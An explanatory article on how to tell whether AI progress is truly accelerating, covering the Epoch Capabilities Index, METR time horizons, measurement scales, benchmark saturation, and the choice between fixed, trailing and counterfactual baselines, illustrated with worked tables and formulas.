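# Detecting a Real Acceleration in AI Progress When the Baseline Is Recent History

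## What an acceleration is and why it is hard to see as it happens

AI progress is the growth in what AI systems can do. Researchers measure it by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the scores against release dates. The slope of the line through those points is the rate of progress, for example the rise in score per year. An acceleration is an increase in that rate.

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about a machine able to design machines better than itself, and computer scientists have returned to the idea ever since. In 2026 it became a question about actual companies, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR estimated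 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The range runs from almost no acceleration to Anthropic doing in about four months what used to take it a year.

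### Level, jump and rate

Much confusion comes from treating any impressive result as an acceleration. In a made-up example, three developers each release a model every six months, and the models are scored on a test where every point represents the same amount of progress.

| Month | A: high level | B: one-off jump | C: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 155 | 105 | 105 |
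| 12 | 160 | 110 | 110 |
| 18 | 165 | 125 | 120 |
| 24 | 170 | 130 | 130 |
| 30 | 175 | 135 | 140 |

Developer A is always ahead and sets a new record with every release, but it gains the same 5 points each time, so its progress never accelerates. After month 12, B gains 15 points in one release and then goes back to gaining 5, while C starts gaining 10 points with every release. B's progress looks more dramatic than C's at month 18, but by month 24 they are level, each having gained 20 points in a year. The size of the last gain would be enough to tell them apart at month 24 if the scores were exact, but if the scores might be off by a few points, it would take until month 30 or later.

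Real data can contain both a jump and an acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability. For three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times faster. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

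C's new rate matters only if it lasts, because a regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces progress. One or two good scores can have other causes. The tests may happen to suit the model, or the company may be catching up with its rivals. The company may also have used far more computing power than usual on one training run. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this brings future capabilities forward by spending at a pace the company cannot keep up. In each case, the scores later return towards the old trend, or at least their growth returns towards the old rate.

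Exponential growth needs a word of its own, because in everyday speech it counts as speeding up. Take the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Suppose it starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, to two hours, then four, then eight. The gains get bigger and a graph in hours curves upwards. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to equal multiples, the same numbers lie on a straight line. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon and *d* the doubling time, then

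log₂ *H*(*t*) = log₂ *H*₀ + *t*/*d*

and the slope, 1/*d*, is constant. Growth of this kind can be very fast, but its rate is steady, and it accelerates only when *d* itself gets shorter. That is the claim in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, where the company puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from an earlier seven. The slope would then have risen by a factor of 7/4, or 1.75.

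An acceleration can be hard to see on a chart. Todd plotted the combined revenue of the leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale and got something close to a straight line, even though revenue had multiplied by 3.2 in 2024, by 4.7 in 2025 and at an annualised 8 in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from combining the companies, since a total can accelerate even if no company in it does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

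### The feedback hypothesis

The main reason for concern that AI progress could speed up is that AI can do AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that are good at research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. Software matters most in the near term, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. If the loop were strong enough, advances that would otherwise take years could arrive in months or less. By contrast, Chan and colleagues regard progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

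They also list factors that could slow progress. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation, and some steps are hard to shorten, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. Economists use a single quantity, the returns to research effort (*r*), to summarise how the effect of a growing workforce compares with that of discoveries becoming harder. Once AI does all of the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain, because the estimates rest on little data and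 simplified models, and the evidence on whether computing power would become the bottleneck is mixed.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress as research gets harder. Heavy use of AI in research is therefore not proof that progress has accelerated. AI could also be contributing a lot even when a chart shows steady progress, because progress might have slowed without it.

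Experts disagree about how likely an acceleration is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that progress on the scale of 2018 to 2024 would soon take only two years, a threefold acceleration. They put it at 18%, even assuming that AI had come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Anthropic concedes that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves that flatten, though it thinks this unlikely.

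A confirmed acceleration would not establish that the loop had begun, because faster growth in computing power or a new training method can also raise the rate of progress. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the acceleration associated with reasoning models to a new training method. A single acceleration may also have more than one cause. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

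### Faster than which "usual"?

To claim that progress is faster than usual, an analyst needs a baseline, which normally comes from the recent past. This is reasonable, since models and tests from many years ago have little in common with today's, but the recent past may already include the acceleration. At month 30, for example, developer C's last three gains were 10 points each, so comparing the latest gain with the preceding year shows no acceleration, although C is improving at twice its original rate. A gradual acceleration is even harder to detect, because the baseline rises along with the current rate and the gap between them may never look large.

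This self-reference problem affects the most prominent finding of 2026, METR's factor of two, which compares Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with an earlier period. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives that period as the previous twelve months; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. Either way, nearly all of it falls after April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to climb 90% faster that month. "Twice as fast as usual" therefore means twice a pace that was probably already high. One cannot simply multiply the two figures, because METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and looked mainly at one company. Still, an older baseline would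 very likely have produced a bigger number.

Whether the older baseline would be better depends on the question. Someone who wants to know if AI has begun to speed up its own development may want to include the gains from reasoning models in the baseline, if those gains came from a new training method that people devised. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 takes this approach, comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. This keeps the baseline fixed, but someone still has to decide when AI began to contribute "much".

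### False alarms and late detection

A method for spotting accelerations can fail by reporting one that has not happened or by reporting a real one too late. The two errors trade off against each other. An analyst who reported accelerations at month 18 in the table would have flagged both B and C. By month 30 only C would still look unusual, but its new rate would have begun a year and a half earlier.

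False alarms do the most harm to developers whom governments slow down without cause, and to people who would have benefited sooner from the delayed technology, including patients. Chan and colleagues add that badly designed powers could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. A false alarm would presumably also make the next one easier to ignore, and some credibility has already been lost. When Anthropic published its evidence on AI that builds AI, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the warnings as possible business strategy.

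Late detection mainly harms people outside the companies. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), dangerous capabilities could arrive before the safeguards against them, while human and institutional responses continue at their usual speed. For example, Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Legal safeguards can also take years to set up.

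*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulates benchmark scores for a world in which the rate of AI progress doubles in 2027, then tests how soon the change can be detected from the scores alone. Detection came about three months after the doubling, by which time the simulated world had made half a year of progress at the old rate. The test was also fairly easy, because the rate doubled cleanly at a single moment. Detection was 27% faster when every model in the simulation sped up than when only a quarter of them did, which suggests that an acceleration starting inside one company would take longer to detect.

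There may already be a real case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later.

### Why the data are thin

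New points appear on the chart only when companies release models, and few releases set a record. Epoch AI lists four record-setting models between September 2024 and mid-April 2025, the last two only sixteen days apart. It warns that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress, and it interpolates between record scores to guard against this.

Each score is also uncertain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored about 154 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Since the record has been rising by about 14 points a year, the interval covers half a year of progress. Time horizon estimates are even less certain for the most capable models, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is around 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as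 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at the faster rate that Anthropic claims. A single score this uncertain is consistent with both the old trend and a much steeper one.

Outsiders also miss some of the evidence or see it late, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. Inside data can make a large difference. Mowshowitz observes that, with public models alone, one could defend the view that Anthropic made a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring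 2026, and otherwise kept to its old rate. That pattern matches developer B, but with the unreleased models added, the points look much more like developer C.

Even that evidence was only partly published. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster. Full publication would not have settled the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine the evidence.

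## Choosing a measure whose slope means something

The score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, is a poor guide to the rate of progress. Suppose a developer's models improve by the same amount with every release. On a typical benchmark they might score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains grow from 7 points to 23 and then shrink back to 7, so a chart would show an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although the pace never changed. This happens because models that are much too weak for the test all score near zero, and models that are much too strong all score near the maximum.

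The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both reduce this problem by covering a wide range of difficulty, but in different ways.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, assigns each model one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The predicted score is then

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

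where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the steepness determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

WinoGrande, an older test of language understanding, has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1 on the paper's scale. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is σ(1.60) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)), or about 83%. The table adds two later models and a made-up harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a steepness of 4.

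| Model | Capability | Predicted score, WinoGrande | Predicted score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

WinoGrande hardly separates o1 from GPT-5, while the harder benchmark separates them easily but would be useless for models weaker than GPT-4. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks show how the two difficulties compare, so models tested on only one of them can go on the same scale. This matters because most models have never been tested on most benchmarks. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced those scores.

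The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so its predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every steepness. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. The paper fixes WinoGrande's difficulty and steepness, whereas Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This choice doesn't affect the detection of an acceleration, because it multiplies the slopes before and after a breakpoint by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. New data can affect it, because Epoch AI fits all the results together, so new results can shift the scores of old models and therefore a baseline built on them.

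Giving each model a single number is a defensible simplification. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Even between benchmarks from different categories, it was 0.68. Claude models, however, do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four numbers instead of one, and the results differ by capability. On agentic capabilities, leading models were reaching the level of skilled human generalists in mid-2026, while on fluid intelligence they had probably passed average people but not experts. If new benchmarks lean towards coding, a company that is strong in coding can appear to speed up on the single index just because the mix of benchmarks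 has changed.

### How METR measures difficulty in human time

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of AI models. METR gets its difficulties from people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, using a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Finally it fits a curve to the successes and failures:

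P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *β* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with log *h* as the model's capability and log *t* as the task's difficulty.

A made-up model with a two-hour horizon and a steepness of 1 (using base-2 logarithms) should succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks, 27% of four-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 46 minutes.

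*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure, put the horizon of models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 worked, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model does not have an even chance on each task at its horizon. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

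METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. If every time were too long by the same factor, the slope would not change, because all the points on a logarithmic chart would move up by the same amount. Errors that vary with task length are more serious because they can change the slope, and the times are least certain for long tasks.

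METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 to better measure performance on long tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken contractors eight hours or less. The new version added longer tasks, which narrowed the uncertainty intervals, though they remained wide. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. If those estimates were typically twice the true length, models reaching that range would appear to gain an extra doubling. At a doubling time of four to seven months, this error would look like four to seven months of additional progress.

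The tasks also come from a narrow field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed a lot. An eight-hour horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to horizons in other areas.

### Are the steps equal?

A measure can rank models as long as it puts them in the right order, but its slope is meaningful only on an interval scale, where steps of the same size represent the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. The next table shows what can go wrong without an interval scale, using made-up scores for six models, released on evenly spaced dates, on two scales that rank them identically.

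| Model | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 |
| 6 | 60 | 90 |

Scale 2 matches Scale 1 up to 30 and counts every point above that twice. Progress is steady on Scale 1, but on Scale 2 the rate of progress doubles after the third model. Halving the distance above 30 on Scale 2 makes the trend straight again. Both scales put the models in the same order, so the order is no reason to prefer either one.

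*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* objects on these grounds to the habit of plotting benchmark scores over time and then analysing them mathematically to find speed-ups and inflection points. General capability has no natural unit, so the ECI takes its unit from the S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the first rise would count more than three times as much as the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried both shapes and found that they fitted about equally well, with the S-curve explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%. The choice probably matters less for the broad trend than for the gap between two neighbouring models, because each model's capability is estimated from several benchmarks.

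Measuring capability in hours leads to odd conclusions, even though hours look like a more natural unit. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Counted in hours, those two months added as much capability as all of AI's previous history. A logarithmic scale avoids this conclusion, and Epoch AI uses one because it makes the trend roughly straight. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't show that going from two seconds to four is the same improvement as going from eight hours to sixteen.

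Epoch AI replies to this kind of objection that absolute slopes on the ECI are meaningless but relative changes in slope still indicate faster or slower progress. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that if scores on a scale fixed in advance rise along a straight line for years and then bend upwards, something has changed, whether in the models or in the tests. The bend needs an explanation even if nobody can say what one point represents. The size of the change is less certain, because "twice as fast" on the ECI means twice as many ECI points per year, and another reasonable scale might give a ratio of 1.5 or 3.

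Some comparisons do not need an interval scale. If one company took twelve months to go from 140 to 150 and a rival took six months to cover the same stretch, the rival was faster on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. This comparison does not work for the frontier of the whole field, which crosses each stretch only once.

Agreement between measures helps a little. The Rosetta Stone paper found that its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A bend that appears in both kinds of measure is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one, though it could still come from something they share, such as a heavy reliance on programming tasks.

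### Running out of hard tasks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the top models. Lee cites MMLU, a 2020 test of broad knowledge. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so the remaining differences between models may be noise.

A benchmark loses precision well before it reaches that stage. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates a model's ECI from a single score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% would place the model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the first range covers less than six weeks of progress and the second nearly seven months. The figures come from a toy model that is least reliable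 near the ends of the curve, but the loss of precision at high scores is clear.

The ECI can avoid saturation by adding harder benchmarks. Epoch AI now calculates it from 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. One of the newer benchmarks is MirrorCode. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56% on it in July, close to the middle of the curve, where a benchmark separates models best. But few models do well on new benchmarks at first, and the Rosetta Stone paper suggests that its method overestimates their difficulty as a result. That could give too much credit to the first model that does well.

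Time horizons are less reliable. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20, a range of more than one doubling. In February 2026, METR described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of four to seven months would take the frontier past 16 hours within about three months. With the same tasks, the measure can therefore show that a frontier model of late 2026 has a long horizon, but not whether the horizon is growing faster than before.

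Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

### Training, test conditions and dates

Companies can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, or report only the flattering results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by estimating models' capabilities separately from 9 "optimized-for" benchmarks and 10 others, all created in 2024 or later so that the difficulty would be similar. A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a score on it. The estimates from those benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year.

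To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the difference each time. The p-values, which give the chance of a gap at least that large from a random split, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so there was no significant evidence of gaming at the usual 0.05 threshold. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also measured only whether scores were inflated, not whether the inflation was growing. A constant boost would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope, but companies putting more effort into benchmarks each year could produce an acceleration that this test would not detect.

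Training towards a whole field is harder to classify, because the models do get better at that field. Epoch AI warns that the measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The way people run a test also affects the score. Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3. In a separate check of top models on the same test, however, Epoch AI found no significant differences from reported scores. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Scores can vary more on tasks that require many steps. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that o1's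 results on programming tests varied widely with the software framework around it.

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, raises a similar problem. Reasoning models can use much more of it than their predecessors, and companies increased it in the same few months that they expanded reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers. A steeper line may therefore partly reflect more compute per question. Gains from extra compute are real progress for someone who wants to know what AI can do at any price, but they are misleading for someone who wants to know whether researchers are finding better methods faster.

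Release dates can distort the slope even when every score is exact. Suppose a company finishes two models twelve months apart, releasing the first after six months of testing and the second after one. The releases are only seven months apart, so progress looks 1.7 times as fast as it was. If a company starts holding its models back for longer, progress looks slower than it was, which can hide a real acceleration. A constant delay does not affect the slope, but it does delay detection. Public charts normally use release dates, whereas a company's internal index, such as Anthropic's AECI, can include unreleased models. METR's chart also has gaps. Testing a model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not test every model. In May 2026, it still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

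### Criteria for choosing

A measure can detect an acceleration only if it has enough room above the current frontier. If the frontier's rate of 14 ECI points a year doubled, the index would need benchmarks that can still separate models 28 points above the current frontier after one year. Time horizons need much more room. Starting at 16 hours and doubling every four months, the frontier would reach 128 hours after a year. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would reach 1,024 hours, about half a working year, and one human attempt at a task that long would cost more than $50,000 at METR's minimum rate.

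Frontier models should also score in the middle range on several tests at once. For its separate indices of fields such as mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. For a frontier trend, it would be sensible to require more than two, and to check whether the slope stays about the same when any one is left out. In the Rosetta Stone paper, 100 random selections of benchmarks gave a median slope of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the full set, with a 95% range from 0.43 to 0.64. With that much variation, a slope ratio of 1.2 would be hard to trust, while a ratio of 2 would be much harder to attribute to the choice of benchmarks.

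Analysts should choose the scale, including any logarithm, before they look for a change in slope. They should also keep the scaffold and computing budget constant, or at least publish them with each score. The date a model was first usable internally is better than the release date, if the company will disclose it. The tasks should match the question. Programming and machine-learning tasks are suitable for measuring whether AI is getting better at AI research, but a claim about AI in general needs tests from fields that companies have not prioritized.

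## Fixing the baseline so that it does not absorb the change

In his 1995 paper *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that experts judged a fishery against its state when their own careers began, rather than against the stock before people had depleted it. Each new generation started with fewer fish and took that number as normal, so the decline within one career could look modest even when the decline over a century was enormous.

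Later research has found the same pattern in many countries, though its size varies widely. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* cites an Italian study in which the youngest fishers regarded over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while other studies found almost no difference between generations. It also warns that older people may misremember the past. Good records can help only if people use them. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes how a British conservation body set restoration goals in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The body based them on data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast changes there since the early nineteenth century.

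The Dogger Bank case is closer to the problem in AI than the fishers' fading memories are. People who track AI progress still remember 2023, and its scores are still in public databases. But a formula that uses only the last two or three years of data excludes older scores as completely as if they had been forgotten.

Unlike a fish stock, which has a natural reference point in its size before people exploited it, AI progress has no natural rate. Its pace in 2023 depended on how much money, computing power and talent companies were using, and the same is true in 2026. An analyst therefore has to choose a reference period and defend the choice. The baseline is also a rate, whereas Pauly's was a level, so a shifting baseline can hide an acceleration even from people who know exactly how capable the models have become.

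### Two accelerations that a trailing baseline loses

A trailing baseline is one that analysts keep recomputing from the most recent months or years. Suppose they raise an alarm whenever the average rate of progress over the last year is at least twice the average rate over the two years before it. This happens when scores rose at least as much in the last year as in the previous two years combined.

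In the first made-up case, the rate grows by 30% a year. The table compares each year's gain with a trailing baseline and with a fixed one from years 1 and 2.

| Year | Gain in points | Ratio, trailing baseline | Ratio, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 13.0 | – | – |
| 3 | 16.9 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 1.47 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 1.47 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 1.47 | 3.23 |
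| 7 | 48.3 | 1.47 | 4.20 |

The trailing ratio never moves, because the baseline grows exactly as fast as the current rate. If the rate multiplies by *g* every year, then

ratio = 2*g*²/(1 + *g*)

which is 1.47 when *g* is 1.3, however long the growth continues. The rate itself doubles about every 2.6 years and is nearly five times as high after six. With the fixed baseline, the alarm sounds at the end of year 5.

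By the same formula, the ratio reaches 2 and the trailing rule raises an alarm only when *g*² is at least 1 + *g*, which means the rate of progress must grow by at least about 62% a year. At 60% a year, the rate would rise more than tenfold in five years without an alarm. A threshold below 1.47 would catch the case in the table, but it would also produce more false alarms and still miss slower growth.

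In the second case, the rate doubles once, from 10 points a year to 20, and stays there.

| Time since the doubling | Last year's gain | Trailing baseline | Ratio, trailing baseline | Ratio, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 20 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 years | 20 | 15 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 years | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |

Here the trailing ratio reaches 2 only momentarily, twelve months after the change. An analyst who checked in months 9 and 15 would get 1.75 and 1.78 and miss the alarm. Even if the rate had tripled, the ratio would stay at 2 or above only from month 6 to month 18. With the doubled rate, the ratio is back at 1 after three years, although models still gain twice as much per year as they did before the change. If a company had to take extra precautions only while the ratio was high, the requirement would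 end even though progress had not slowed.

Something similar could happen to METR's estimate for Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, a 2026 report by the site Bot Mutiny, puts Anthropic's pace on the company's own capability index at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose that Anthropic keeps up its present pace for another year and METR then repeats the comparison with the baseline moved forward twelve months. About 12 of the 19 baseline months would then come from the faster period, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2. A reader who saw only the two ratios might conclude that the acceleration was nearly over.

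### Fixed, trailing and counterfactual baselines

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recommends a fixed baseline because, if progress accelerates continuously and the baseline moves with it, a break in the trend may never appear, however large the total increase. It suggests taking the baseline from either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The longer period allows a more precise estimate, but if progress had already sped up by 2024, it also gives a lower baseline, which makes an alarm easier to trigger.

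The choice of baseline period can change how large an acceleration appears. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year when the analysis began in 2023, but by 0.42 when it included earlier models. A current rate of 0.84 would be twice the lower figure but about 1.5 times the higher one. The older data are sparse, which is a good reason to prefer the later start, as the paper does, but an analyst who wanted a particular answer could pick the period that gave it. Epoch AI leaves models released before 2023 out of the public version of the index, so its users don't have this choice.

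A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of how fast progress would be now if AI were not contributing to AI research. Anthropic's policy of April 2026, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, used one. It can give a very different answer from a fixed baseline. Suppose progress runs at 14 points a year, as it did in the reference period, but would have slowed to 10 without AI because research has become harder. The fixed baseline gives a ratio of 1, while the counterfactual baseline gives 1.4. Now suppose a surge in computing power has pushed the rate to 28, and the rate would have been 25 without AI. The fixed baseline gives 2, and the counterfactual baseline gives 1.12.

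| Baseline | What it detects | What it misses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing | A recent, sudden change | Gradual acceleration, and any change older than the window | Recent scores on current tests |
| Fixed | Any sizeable rise since the reference period, sudden or gradual | AI contributions that merely offset a slowdown | Old and new models on one scale |
| Counterfactual | AI's contribution, even when the trend looks steady | Acceleration with other causes | Staffing, computing power and AI use inside companies, and a model of how they produce progress |

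The trailing baseline is the easiest to compute, and it suits someone who wants to know whether the pace has changed in the last few months. The fixed baseline is the better default for testing a claim that AI progress as a whole has moved to a faster pace. The counterfactual baseline comes closest to what people worry about, but nobody can observe it, so two analysts with the same scores could reach different answers if they disagree about how much AI has helped.

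### The case against a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline becomes less useful after the first real acceleration. If Epoch AI's estimate of a 90% speed-up in April 2024 is right, the ECI rose by a little over 7 points a year before then, compared with about 14 now. An ordinary year's progress is now 1.9 times that earlier rate. An alarm set at 1.5 times the earlier rate would have sounded by the end of 2024 and would still be sounding. People would reasonably start to ignore it, and it could not show whether another acceleration had begun in late 2025.

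The evidence for a baseline can also weaken with age, even if the baseline itself stays fixed. Once companies withdraw old models, outsiders cannot test them on new benchmarks. The comparison between 2023 and 2026 then depends on a chain of overlapping benchmarks, and an error anywhere in the chain affects the ratio.

One remedy is to keep several baselines, each labelled with its dates. For the ECI, one could run from January 2023 to March 2024 and another from April 2024 to September 2025. If the rate then rose from 14 to 21 points a year, the ratio to the older baseline would go from 1.9 to 2.8 and the ratio to the newer one from 1 to 1.5. The ratio to the newer baseline would show that the pace had changed again, and the ratio to the older one would show the total change. Todd similarly accepts that the trend got faster, then asks whether the newest models break from the faster trend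 that followed 2024. A headline such as "twice as fast" should include the baseline's dates so that readers know which comparison it describes.

Another remedy is to report the cumulative departure, the distance between the current score and the score that the old trend would have produced by now. If *C*(*t*) is the score at time *t*, and *r*₀ is the baseline rate up to time *t*₀, then

departure = *C*(*t*) − [*C*(*t*₀) + *r*₀(*t* − *t*₀)]

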